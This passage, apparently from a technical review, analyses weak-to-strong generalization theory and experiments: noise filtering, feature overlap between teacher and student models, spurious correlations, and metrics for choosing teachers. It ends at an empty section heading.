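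Charikar and colleagues raise the possibility of using this result to search for teachers with which the student disagrees strongly, but a large misfit has the same drawback as a large gain. In the one-feature table, the misfit is 0.36 for the teacher with h = 0.4 and 0.11 for the teacher with h = 0.9, although the second teacher produces the better student. Their practical rule avoids this problem by choosing the teacher whose error minus the misfit is smallest. In the one-feature example, that difference is exactly the student's error. The rule requires correct labels to estimate the teacher's error.

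If the student can't represent the target, disagreement may also mean that the student has discarded something correct. The identity then gives

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2\,\langle (I-P_s)f,\,(I-P_s)g\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average product over inputs. In the last film example the misfit is 1, because the student drops the plot score from the weak labels, but the average product is also 1 and the gain is −1. The correction can never exceed $2\sqrt{\rho_s\cdot\text{misfit}}$ in size. This fits the more general theorem of Charikar and colleagues, which allows for an imperfect student by adding an error term proportional to the square root of its approximation error.

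### Penalties and early stopping

The identity also requires the student to project the weak labels exactly. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early shrinks the student's predictions, and the teacher's error can then cancel some of that shrinkage. Li and Cai give a formula with an extra term for this effect and prove that the term is zero for all targets and teachers only when the student is an orthogonal projection.

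Suppose the student's only feature is the target y, with variance 1, and a penalty shrinks everything it learns by 20%. Trained on correct labels, the strong model predicts 0.8y, with an error of 0.04. A teacher that predicts 1.3y has an error of 0.09, but its student predicts 0.8 × 1.3y = 1.04y, with an error of 0.0016. The student beats the strong ceiling, and PGR is 177%.

Early stopping can also produce a gain where the combined formula predicts none, as it does for the very wide student that Oliveira and Paquette analyse. How much this student gains depends on how fast it learns each part of the target. When the parts differ in complexity, the best stopping time for one can be wrong for another, which can keep the student from reaching the best possible improvement.

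### Gains that need a larger student

In Dong and colleagues' theory, a student with fewer dimensions than its teacher always filters out some noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse a setting in which the student instead needs more features than the teacher. Only a few of the input coordinates have high variance, and these determine the target. The student's and teacher's features are random mixtures of all the coordinates. The labels have no noise and the teacher trains on unlimited data, so it errs only because it has too few features.

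Their main simulation has 400 coordinates, 20 of which matter, and a teacher with 16 features. With unlimited weak labels, their formulas predict a gain if the student has more than 24 features and fewer than 400. Adding features helps because it lowers the student's own approximation error, which reduces the gain in Li and Cai's identity. At 400 features, the gain disappears because the student can express anything the teacher can and therefore copies the teacher.

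The number of weak labels also matters more than the combined calculation suggests. For a student with 320 features, the formulas predict a gain with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels or with more than about 650. In between, the student does worse than its teacher, especially near 320 labels, where there are as many labels as features and the student greatly amplifies errors.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's other model, in which teacher and student have identical features, shows the same dependence on the number of labels. In a simulation with 400 features and 200 correct labels with fairly low noise, the student began to beat its teacher at about 17 weak labels. With 400 or more weak labels, the student copies the teacher exactly. With fewer labels than features, it keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and tends to keep more along high-variance directions. If all directions had equal variance,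 it would lose signal and noise in the same proportion and there would be no gain.

It is unclear how far these small linear models carry over to language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite one encouraging parallel. In a distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), too many teacher-labelled examples drove the student's advantage towards zero, even though a large difference in capacity remained.

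### When the labelled and unlabelled inputs differ

The calculations above also assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study what happens when they do not. Their example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a model can learn to rely on the background, which correlates with the animal but does not determine it. Photographs with the usual background form the majority group, and those with an unusual one, such as a cow in a desert, form the minority group.

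In their theory both models can express the correct labels exactly through a set of core features, which describe the animal. Each model also has features that combine the animal with information about the group. Label noise is the only source of error. Let $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ be the minority's share of the labelled, unlabelled and test inputs. If the two models encode the group in unrelated ways and there are many weak labels, the errors are proportional to

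$$\text{teacher: } p+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2r,\qquad \text{student: } 1+(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2r,$$

where r measures how far apart the groups are and p − 1 is the number of group features that the teacher uses.

Suppose p = 2, r = 20, the labelled data are 40% minority and the test data are balanced. The teacher's error is then 2.2 units. If the unlabelled data are also 40% minority, the student's error is 1 unit. If the unlabelled data are only 10% minority, the student's error rises to 2.8 units, which is higher than the teacher's, even though the two models' group features do not overlap.

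This happens because overlap depends on the inputs as well as the models. Noise makes the teacher give some wrong weight to the group features. When both sets of inputs have the same mix of groups, the resulting mistakes average out across the groups, and a student that lacks those features can't reproduce them. If the mix changes, the mistakes no longer average out, which leaves an error that varies only with the core features and that the student can reproduce.

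The point at which the gain turns negative is less certain than the direction of the effect. The formula uses only the variance of the group features within each group, but photographs from two well-separated groups also vary between the groups. Including the between-group variance makes the teacher's weights on those features more precise. In the example above, a student without group information would then still beat its teacher on a balanced test set, though by less than it would with matching data.

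Liu and colleagues also tested the prediction on four image datasets, training only a classifier on top of frozen pretrained networks. When the teacher's labelled data were balanced, the average gain rose as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher had trained on the original, heavily imbalanced data, the gain was positive for unlabelled data with the same imbalance, but shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced and so less like the teacher's.

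They reduced the problem by retraining the student on the weakly labelled examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement less. Average accuracy improved for 67 of the 70 combinations of models and data they tried.

### When the student's features change during training

Full fine-tuning can change the student's features, as the probing results of Burns and colleagues suggested. When it does, the overlap measured before training describes only where the student starts. Yao and colleagues analyse a student whose output is a fixed nonlinear function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. The target has the same form with different weights, so the student can match it exactly, but whether it learns to do so depends on its starting point.

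If the number of examples is only proportional to the number of inputs, a student starting from random weights makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining can bring the weights close enough to the target for weak labels to move them closer, until the teacher's bias stops further progress. For three example functions, a conservative bound guarantees this improvement only when the weights start within 0.6° to 6.1° of the target, depending on the function, but in simulations they improved from as far as about 50° away. The teacher in this model has the same form as the student, so a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would become a copy of the teacher, and any advantage over the teacher has to appear before that point.

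Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer network that learns to predict a reward made up of several tasks. Each task depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has given the student a subspace of dimension $s$ that contains the direction for the teacher's task, but not the direction itself. During weak-to-strong training, many of the student's neurons rotate towards that direction. The number of examples this takes grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on the full input dimension. In a theory with fixed features, the direction would have to be either available or missing from the start.

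Unlike plain weak-to-strong training, their procedure trains the student mostly on inputs from the relevant subspace and first applies a nonlinear transformation to the weak labels. The theorem guarantees alignment with the target direction only to within about the teacher's error, so it does not show that the student outperforms the teacher on the teacher's task. The student's proven advantage is that it keeps most of what it knew about the other tasks. In the same model, ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from the whole space makes the student forget tasks whose directions are similar to the one it is learning.

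## Experiments on whether lower overlap gives larger gains

The noise-filtering theory predicts that a student gains more from a teacher whose features overlap less with its own. Dong and colleagues tested this in a simulation, on two image datasets, and on film reviews, and report support in every case. The simulation confirms their formulas, but in a task that the teacher mostly cannot represent. For the real models tested on images and reviews, the published overlaps depend almost entirely on model size, so we can't tell from these tests whether low overlap helps.

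### A simulation with adjustable overlap

Each simulated input is a list of 20,000 independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The target uses only the first 300 of them,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{300}\frac{\theta_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{i}},$$

where θ is a random vector of length 1 with 20,000 entries. The student's features are the first 100 coordinates, and the teacher's are a block of 200 consecutive coordinates. Sliding the block changes the overlap. It runs from coordinate 91 to 290 for an overlap of 10, and from 11 to 210 for an overlap of 90.

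Dong and colleagues ran each setting 40 times for a range of sample sizes, and the measured errors followed their formulas. With a noise variance of 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student beat both the teacher and the strong baseline, given enough weak labels and a moderate number of correct ones. With an overlap of 90, it still beat the teacher but not the baseline. Both PGR and the outperforming ratio fell as the overlap rose from 10 to 50 to 90.

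These results depend on an unusual target. Because θ has length 1 and 20,000 entries, each squared entry averages 1/20,000. The expected variance of the target is therefore

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\frac1i=\frac{6.28}{20{,}000}\approx 0.0003,$$

against a noise variance of 0.01. (A single random draw typically differs from this average by about 30%.) The published bound on the approximation errors supports this reading of the set-up. For an overlap of 10, the two errors add up to about 0.0003, and Dong and colleagues state that the sum is below 0.0004. If θ had been a unit vector in only the 300 relevant dimensions, the sum would have been about 0.02.

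The same arithmetic gives the share of the target that each model can express. The student's 100 coordinates cover 5.19/6.28, or 83% of the variance. With an overlap of 10, the teacher's block covers

$$\frac{\sum_{i=91}^{290}1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{300}1/i}=\frac{1.17}{6.28}\approx 19\%.$$

The student can learn about the target only through directions that both models have, and the ten shared coordinates account for less than 2% of the target's variance. The next table combines these variance shares with the error formulas, for 400 correct labels and 5,000 weak ones.

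| Overlap | Share of target in teacher's features | Share in both models' features | Teacher error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 2% | 0.0106 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 25% | 11% | 0.0105 | 0.0030 |
| 90 | 48% | 36% | 0.0104 | 0.0049 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 0.0003, which is lower than every error in the table. Lower overlap helps here because a student can learn almost nothing from the weak labels except noise, so it does better when it can copy less of its teacher. With an overlap of 10, the teacher would need more than 35,000 correct labels to beat a constant prediction of zero.

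Dong and colleagues motivate their theory by asking why gains occur when both models are capable of the task. In the simulation, the teacher misses 81% of the target, so it isn't capable in any ordinary sense. The simulation meets their formal condition, that the approximation errors are much smaller than the noise variance, only because the whole target is also much smaller than the noise variance.

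The missing part starts to matter in the low-noise runs, with a noise variance of 0.0004, where the student could fail to beat its teacher. For an overlap of 10 and 5,000 weak labels, the formulas predict that the student is more accurate than its teacher only below about 2,500 correct labels, where the teacher is so noisy that a student that learns almost nothing does better. Above that number, the teacher has learned enough of the target to be more accurate than the student.

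Liu and colleagues, who include Dong and Lei from the earlier paper, later ran a simulation without this problem. Both models had the same 2,048 core features, which determined the label exactly, and only the similarity of their group features varied. The gain again fell as the similarity rose. This is a fairer check of the prediction because every teacher could represent the target. But the data still followed the theory's Gaussian assumptions, so the simulation tests the algebra and can't show whether the features of real networks behave the same way.

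### Faces, coloured digits and film reviews

The main test on real models uses UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs labelled with ages from 0 to 116. Dong and colleagues trained on up to 20,000 photographs and tested on the other 3,708. The student was always CLIP ViT-B/32, and the teachers were five ResNets, a standard family of image networks. All the models were linear probes, fitted by least squares with a tiny penalty.

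PGR and the outperforming ratio tended to be higher with the three larger ResNets as teachers than with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The larger networks have a higher dimension than the student under the 99% count, and the reported overlap is a smaller share of that dimension. Dong and colleagues took both facts as consistent with their theory. The student's error also tended to be lower with ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 as the teacher than with ResNet-18, so the advantage appeared in absolute error as well as in the relative measures.

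For the second image test, they used ColoredMNIST, in which a model decides whether a coloured handwritten digit is 0–4 or 5–9. To separate the effects of overlap and dimension, they chose four ResNet teachers with similar dimensions but different reported overlaps. The student was DINOv2-S14, another pretrained image network. The two teachers with the lower reported overlaps, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, gave a higher PGR and outperforming ratio than the other two.

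The language test used film-review sentiment from SST-2, with Electra as the student and four BERT models of increasing size as teachers. Every weight was trainable, and the student's loss included the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, which rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions. Dong and colleagues extend their theory to full fine-tuning by using the gradients at the pretrained weights as fixed features. Awano and Suzuki therefore list it among the analyses that treat the student's features as given, which is only an approximation in full fine-tuning. The theory doesn't cover the confidence term, which can produce gains regardless of the overlap.

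### The overlaps reported for faces

Dong and colleagues placed a random matrix between the two models' sets of directions, so their method should return the overlap expected by chance, which is the product of the two dimensions divided by one model's width (its number of features). This can be checked against the published values. The student has a dimension of 443 and a width of 768.

| Teacher | Width | Dimension | Reported overlap | 443 × dimension / smaller width | Reported overlap / dimension |
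|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.86 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.79 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.10 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.75 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.75 | 0.58 |

The largest discrepancy is 0.14%, so anyone who knows the dimensions can calculate these overlaps almost exactly without running either network on a photograph.

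The last column matters most, because Dong and colleagues interpret the gains using overlap as a share of the teacher's dimension. When the overlap is at its chance value, the teacher's dimension cancels out of this ratio, leaving 443/512 for the two narrow teachers and 443/768 for the three wide ones. The five ratios therefore only divide the ResNets into two groups by width. Dong and colleagues link ResNet-50's slightly better student to a smaller overlap than ResNet-152's, but that overlap is smaller only because ResNet-50's dimension is smaller.

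Dong and colleagues also conclude from this table that the features of real models are not aligned, because the overlaps are well below the dimensions. Their method would lead to that conclusion for any pair of models of these sizes. Comparing CLIP with an exact copy of itself through a random rotation of its 768 features would give an expected overlap of 443²/768, or about 256, when the correct value is 443.

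This calculation uses only the published tables. Finding the true overlaps, which could be higher or lower than the reported ones, would require the saved features. Two networks that both represent age well must share at least one direction that varies with age, but their overlap could still take a very wide range of values.

### The overlaps reported for digits and reviews

The same check on ColoredMNIST turns up a further problem. The student has a dimension of 28 and a width of 384.

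| Teacher | Width | Dimension | Reported overlap | 28 × dimension / larger width | 28 × dimension / smaller width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18-D | 512 | 117 | 6.23 | 6.40 | 8.53 |
| ResNet-34-D | 512 | 127 | 7.07 | 6.95 | 9.26 |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 121 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 8.82 |
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 128 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 9.33 |

This time the reported values match the chance formula with the larger width as the divisor. The match is looser, partly because a random matrix gives more scatter when the dimensions are small. A single random draw would typically be within about 2.4% of its average. The values for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are 5% and 7% above their chance averages, somewhat more than scatter would explain, but the excess is 0.09 and 0.13 of a dimension.

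The change of divisor means that Dong and colleagues scaled the random matrix differently in the two experiments. With the scaling from the face experiment, all four overlaps would be between 8.5 and 9.3, as the last column shows. The fourfold difference between the two pairs of teachers, which was the reason for choosing these four, would disappear. The teachers have similar dimensions, but no one has shown that their overlaps with the student differ.

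Even if the reported overlaps were right, they would predict only a small difference in PGR. In the noise-filtering theory with plenty of weak labels, a student removes a share of its teacher's noise equal to one minus the overlap divided by the teacher's dimension. That is 95% for ResNet-18-D and 99% for ResNet-101. A student with only 28 dimensions would remove at least 76% even if all of them lay inside the teacher's subspace. (The outperforming ratio is more sensitive, because it compares the overlap with the student's dimension.)

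For SST-2, the features are gradients, with one entry per trainable weight. Dong and colleagues ran both models on the same N reviews, which gave two tables of N rows. They randomly sampled D columns from each table, where D was 1% of the smaller model's number of weights. Then they found each table's main directions across the columns and computed the overlap between the two sets.

This procedure uses no random matrix, but it has the same flaw. Column 17 corresponds to one sampled weight in Electra and an unrelated one in BERT. Making the tables equally wide allows the matrix multiplication but doesn't make the columns comparable. Row 17 is the same review for both models, so the comparison should have used directions across the rows. The test also takes its dimensions from the trainable-parameter counts of Aghajanyan and colleagues, whereas the theorem uses the rank of the covariance.

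With 700 for Electra's dimension, the chance values are as follows.

| Teacher | Sampled columns D | Dimension | Reported overlap | 700 × dimension / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 44,000 | 7,000 | 81.1 | 111.4 |
| BERT-Mini | 112,000 | 8,500 | 38.7 | 53.1 |
| BERT-Small | 288,000 | 8,000 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| BERT-Medium | 414,000 | 4,000 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The reported overlaps differ from chance by 26% to 35%, far more than in the image tests. Gradients are much larger for some weights than for others, so their main directions are probably concentrated on some columns and do not behave like uniformly random ones. Still, the chance formula reproduces the order of the four teachers and most of the tenfold decline. The reported overlap also falls with every increase in teacher size, so even a perfect relationship between overlap and gain could be due to size.

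### What else differed between the teachers

The image tests gave no usable overlaps, so they show only that wide ResNets had larger relative gains than narrow ones. One likely reason is overfitting. Dong and colleagues argue that the 99% count approximates a model's effective dimension because the penalty on large weights suppresses the remaining directions. But their penalty for the face data was 0.000001, close to the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic.

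In ResNet-50, 1,526 of the 2,048 directions fall below the 99% cutoff. A penalty of 0.000001 would suppress a typical one of these only if the total variance of all 2,048 features were below about 0.15, or less than 0.0001 per feature. Unless the features were on a very small scale, the teacher could use nearly all its directions to fit noise. When correct labels are scarce, a wide teacher's predictions would then have much more variance than expected from the 99% count, and its student would have more to filter out. This would be consistent with the noise-filtering theory, but the cause would be the teacher's high dimension, regardless of the overlap.

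The ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 teachers are also stronger networks than the ResNet-18 teacher, and their features may simply cover more of the task. That would explain the student's lower error under Xue and colleagues' theory, in which a student does better when its teacher can represent more of what the task requires.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) shows how much the teacher's accuracy can affect PGR when overlap is held fixed. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image network, and the student was DINO, a much stronger one. Liu and Alahi made a series of teachers by retraining only AlexNet's final classification layer for different numbers of steps, so every teacher had the same features and the same overlap with the student. PGR was high when the teacher's accuracy was close to the strong ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the teacher got worse. Comparisons between teachers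 therefore have to account for accuracy before attributing any difference in PGR to overlap.

### Adding noise to the labels

Dong and colleagues found that PGR and the outperforming ratio rose as they increased label noise, a result that doesn't depend on measuring overlap. They added random noise to the ages in the face data and randomly flipped some of the ColoredMNIST labels. The ColoredMNIST runs all used ResNet-101 to teach DINOv2, so differences between teachers can't explain the result there.

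This is the best evidence in the paper that students filter out label noise in practice. The theory predicts this result, because adding noise increases the part of the teacher's error that a student can remove without changing the approximation error. The rise in the outperforming ratio also shows that noise hurts a strong model more when it trains directly on the noisy labels than when it learns from a teacher trained on them.

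A student might filter noise because its features have a lower intrinsic dimension than its teacher's, because they overlap little with the teacher's, or because its training regularises it better. Any of these would make the relative gain rise with the noise. The intrinsic dimension is 28 for DINOv2 here and 121 for ResNet-101, so low dimension alone could explain most of the filtering. To isolate the effect of overlap, an experiment would have to add the same noise to teachers that differ only in their overlap with the student.

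Liu and colleagues' follow-up does not revisit the earlier estimates. Its main results on real images are averages over pairs of models. They do not relate each pair's gain to measured overlap, though the five frozen networks and four datasets would be well suited to such a comparison.

### Comparing mistakes instead of features

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, avoid the problem of matching features by comparing the models' answers. Dong and colleagues cite their result as agreeing with the theory of overlap. Their measure of similarity is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

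$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. For questions with two options it is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2),$$

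where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. Suppose two fully confident models are right on 70% and 80% of questions. By chance they would agree on 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% of them. If they actually agree on 81%, the similarity is 0.19/0.38 = 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and models that make the same mistakes score higher.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2) with three students (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, including sentiment, grammar and reading comprehension, all converted to two-option questions, for a total of 180 runs. Before weak-to-strong training, they measured the similarity between the teacher and the strong model with only a classification layer added. The less similar the two were,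 the more the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

"Improvement" here means the student's final accuracy minus its own starting accuracy, not the teacher's accuracy. On average, the student started at 75.1% and finished at 82.5%, while its teacher scored 79.2%. Of the 7.4-point improvement, 4.1 points brought the student up to the teacher's level and 3.3 points were a gain over the teacher. A strong model trained on correct labels reached 86.3%, so PGR was about 46%.

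The strong baseline also did better than the student. The teacher's labelled half of the data was the same size as the student's half, so the baseline's 86.3% is roughly what a developer would get by training the strong model on the labels used to train the teacher.

### What the accuracy gap explains

When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the teacher and the untrained student, the correlation between similarity and improvement fell from −0.85 to −0.35. Similarity explained 72% of the variance in improvement before this control, and 12% of the variance that the accuracy gap left unexplained. If the accuracy gap correlates equally strongly with similarity and with improvement, each of those correlations must be about 0.88 in size.

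Part of the relationship between low similarity and large improvement is built into the measures. Suppose a student starts at 60% accuracy and its teacher is at 90%. They must disagree on at least 30% of questions, so they can agree on at most 70%. Chance agreement is 58%, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. A student that starts at 85% with the same teacher could have a similarity of up to 0.77. If both students then learn to copy the teacher exactly, the first improves by 30 points and the second by 5. The less similar student improves more, even though neither outperforms the teacher.

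The correction for chance agreement adjusts for how often unrelated models would agree, but it doesn't remove this effect, because the highest possible score still depends on the accuracy gap. The raw correlation is therefore weak evidence for any theory of weak-to-strong gains, and the partial correlation is the figure to use. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that it matters how well teacher and student complement each other, as well as how accurate the teacher is. The partial correlation supports this, but much more weakly than the raw correlation does.

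Its statistical strength is also uncertain. Goel and colleagues report p < 0.01, but they also note that similarity varies much less between model pairs on the same task than between tasks, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. A partial correlation of −0.35 would need more than 50 independent observations to reach p < 0.01. With 15, it would have to be about −0.53 to reach even p < 0.05.

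This also limits how a developer can use the result, which suggests that weak-to-strong training adds more on tasks where the two models differ. A developer usually has a fixed task and wants to choose a teacher. That requires comparing teachers on the same task, and similarity hardly varied between them in this study.

Goel and colleagues also tried three weaker teachers but dropped them because the student got worse on some tasks, where the teacher was less accurate than the untrained student. Dropping these teachers removes some of the cases where a teacher that differed from the student did harm, which could make such differences look more useful than they are. They also dropped HellaSwag, which would have been the study's sixteenth dataset, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60% on it.

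### Noise or complementary knowledge

Even a strong relationship between dissimilarity and gain would not identify the mechanism. In Dong and colleagues' theory, a teacher with different features helps because its errors act like random noise for the student. Goel and colleagues propose that such a teacher has learned things the student hasn't, and that the student learns some of them from it. In the theory with frozen features, a student can't learn anything its own features can't express, even if it is correct.

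To separate the two sources of knowledge, they sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels answered them correctly.

| Teacher | Strong model trained on correct labels | Accuracy of the weak-to-strong student |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 71.9% |
| right | wrong | 42.2% |
| wrong | wrong | about 12% |

In the first row, the student avoided almost three quarters of the teacher's mistakes on new questions, but only 56% on the questions it trained on. So some of the mistakes it reproduced in training didn't carry over to new questions, which is what we would expect if part of its fit to the weak labels were benign. The confidence term in the loss may also have contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

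The second row is the evidence for complementary knowledge. The student was right on 42% of the questions that only the teacher had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers would occur without any transfer. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on the other half of the data changes about 10% of its answers, and the changes are probably more common on questions where two models disagree. But 42% is far above 10%, so the students probably learned something from their teachers that training on correct labels had not brought out.

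If dissimilarity does help, for either reason, dissimilar models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

### Measuring overlap on shared inputs

A direct test of the theory needs a measure that compares both models on the same inputs. Two options are the canonical correlations described earlier and linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which rescales the variance-weighted overlap to lie between 0 and 1. Neither requires the models to have equal widths.

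*Latent-MOPD* (2026) measures similarity between recent language models, though in ordinary distillation rather than weak-to-strong training. It compares a 1.5-billion-parameter student, a distilled version of Qwen, with six teachers on the same responses to 192 prompts. For teachers from a different model family, CKA fell to about 0.12 at the 13th of 28 layers, was high again by the 21st, and was between 0.54 and 0.64 at the last layer, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for teachers from the same family. The similarity of two language models therefore depends on the layer, so a test of the theory has to specify which layer's features it uses, or use the gradients instead. Similarity also didn't determine which layers were best to train on, so choosing them required separate experiments.

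*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) tests the related idea that weak-to-strong training takes place in a low-dimensional space. In its experiments, the signal was concentrated in a few directions, and students did best partway through training, especially those with a smaller intrinsic dimension. These results support the emphasis on dimension, but they concern how each student learns, not whether overlap with the teacher affects the gain.

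Xue and colleagues compare teacher and student on the same inputs to predict the student's error. No published experiment seems to have tested the narrower claim that lower overlap produces larger gains by using this kind of paired comparison with teachers of similar accuracy and dimension.

Goel and colleagues say that proving cause and effect would require making a model less similar to another without harming its abilities, which they call a challenging open problem. This should be easier with linear probes. An experimenter could run two frozen networks on the same images and find the directions they share. Some of those directions will not help predict the label. Replacing them in the teacher with equally unhelpful directions that the student lacks would reduce only the overlap between the two, leaving the teacher's dimension and its ability to represent the task unchanged.

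## Predicting the student's error without correct labels

A developer choosing between several teachers would like to know, before training anything, which one will produce the best student. Xue and colleagues propose a metric that predicts this without correct labels. It compares the teacher's and student's representations on the same inputs, which avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates in the overlaps that Dong and colleagues reported. In their experiments, the metric's ranking of teachers agreed well with the students' final errors. However, the metric may mostly reflect how good each teacher is, and Xue and colleagues did not compare it with the teachers' own accuracy.

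### Replacing the labels with a worst case

In their theorem, the prediction gap is approximately $\|P_s(I-P_w)y/\sqrt N\|^2$, the part of the correct labels y that the student's principal features can express and the teacher's cannot. Only y is unknown. Xue and colleagues remove it by bounding the gap for every possible list of labels of the same size:

$$\text{prediction gap}\le C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2+o(1).$$

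C is the mean square of the correct labels, which equals their variance if their mean is zero. The operator norm, written with the subscript "op", is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Since the vector here is a list of labels, the norm corresponds to the labelling on which this teacher would hold the student back most. C is the same for every teacher on a given dataset, so the teachers' ranking under the bound depends only on the norm.

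In the first film example, the student's features captured plot and acting, while the teacher's captured only plot. The norm of $P_s(I-P_w)$ is 1, because this operator leaves a rating that depends only on acting unchanged. The actual ratings also depended on plot and soundtrack, so C and the bound are both 3, while the true gap is 1. If the ratings had depended only on plot, the gap would have been zero, but the norm would still have been 1.

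With two classes labelled +1 and −1, C is always 1, so the vanishing term is the only unknown in the bound. But the bound is rarely a useful guarantee. If the norm is close to 1, even a student that always predicted zero would satisfy it. The metric is more promising for ranking teachers than for estimating the error.

When $P_s$ and $P_w$ are exact projections, the norm is the sine of the largest angle between a direction in the student's subspace and the teacher's subspace. It therefore depends only on the student direction that the teacher covers worst. Suppose the student has 100 directions and can express the target. The table gives the prediction gap as a share of the target's variance for two invented teachers.

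| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal angles | 99 of 0° and one of 90° | 100 of 45° |
| Norm | 1 | 0.71 |
| Gap for the worst target | 100% | 25% |
| Average gap over all target directions | 1% | 25% |

The metric ranks teacher 2 higher, but teacher 1 is far better for a typical target. The overlap dimension is 99 for teacher 1 and 50 for teacher 2, so it would rank them correctly for most tasks. A worst-case measure is safer only if the target might well lie in the one direction that teacher 1 lacks.

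Xue and colleagues also derive a second bound, by splitting the labels into the part that the student's features can express and the rest. The size of the rest is roughly the square root of the strong ceiling's error, which gives

$$\text{prediction gap}\le\Big(\sqrt C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|_{\mathrm{op}}+\sqrt{\text{ceiling error}}\Big)^2+o(1).$$

In the example where the student's error was 0.16, the teacher's main feature had a squared correlation of 0.6 with the label, and C was 1. The first norm is √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so the first bound is 0.4. The second norm is 0.4 and the ceiling's error is zero, so the second bound is 0.16, which equals the true gap. With the same norms and a ceiling error of 0.09, the second bound would be (0.4 + 0.3)² = 0.49, looser than the first. The second bound is tighter here only when the ceiling error is below about 0.05.

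The ceiling's error can't be measured without correct labels, but it is the same for every teacher, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In the experiments, the two norms were about equally informative. This is not surprising, since for exact projections the second norm is the square of the first, so both rank teachers identically.

### Computing the metric

The theorem defines the principal part of a representation by how reliably a sample measures it, which nobody can check without knowing the whole population. Xue and colleagues use an approximation based on variance:

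1. Run both pretrained models on the same N unlabelled inputs and record their representations. If training will change only a linear layer, use the final-layer embeddings, with a constant 1 added to represent the layer's bias term. If training will change the whole model, use the activations of all layers, normalised layer by layer and joined into one long vector.
2. Keep the high-variance part of each representation. For embeddings, this means the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are at least α times the largest one. For the much longer activation vectors, it means the individual coordinates whose variance exceeds α times the largest coordinate's variance, which avoids an expensive eigenvalue calculation.
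3. For each model, form the N × N kernel matrix K of inner products between the inputs' remaining representations.
4. Calculate $P=\frac1N K\big(\frac1N K+\beta I\big)^{-1}$, where β stands for every influence that limits how closely the model fits its labels. These include the explicit penalty, the effect of the discarded directions and early stopping.
5. Multiply $P_s$ by $I-P_w$ and take the largest singular value of the product, which is its operator norm.

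The two models can have different widths, and neither needs fine-tuning, which makes the method much cheaper than training a student for every teacher.

The regularisation in step 4 is essential. With exact projections, the norm is 1 for every teacher that has fewer principal directions than the student, because the student must have some direction perpendicular to all of the teacher's. A positive β makes the norm depend on the missing direction's variance. Suppose β is 0.1 for both models and the student has two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.1. Each teacher in the table has one or both of these directions, with the same variances.

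| Teacher's directions | Norm with exact projections | Norm with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| High-variance direction only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Low-variance direction only | 1 | 0.91 |

The second teacher lacks the low-variance direction. $P_s$ keeps 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5 of that direction, so the norm is 0.5. For the third teacher, $P_s$ keeps 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91 of the direction that the teacher lacks. The metric thus gives more weight to directions along which the student's representation varies more, but these may not be the directions that matter more for the task.

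A fixed β also makes the metric depend on the scale of the features. If we double all the features of the first teacher, its variances quadruple and the norm falls from 0.25 to 0.10, although a linear layer could still express the same functions. This dependence is partly realistic, since gradient descent over a fixed number of steps learns high-variance directions faster. But when different models share one β, some differences between their scores may come from scale alone. The layer-by-layer normalisation should reduce this problem for activation vectors.

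### Three experiments with a fixed student

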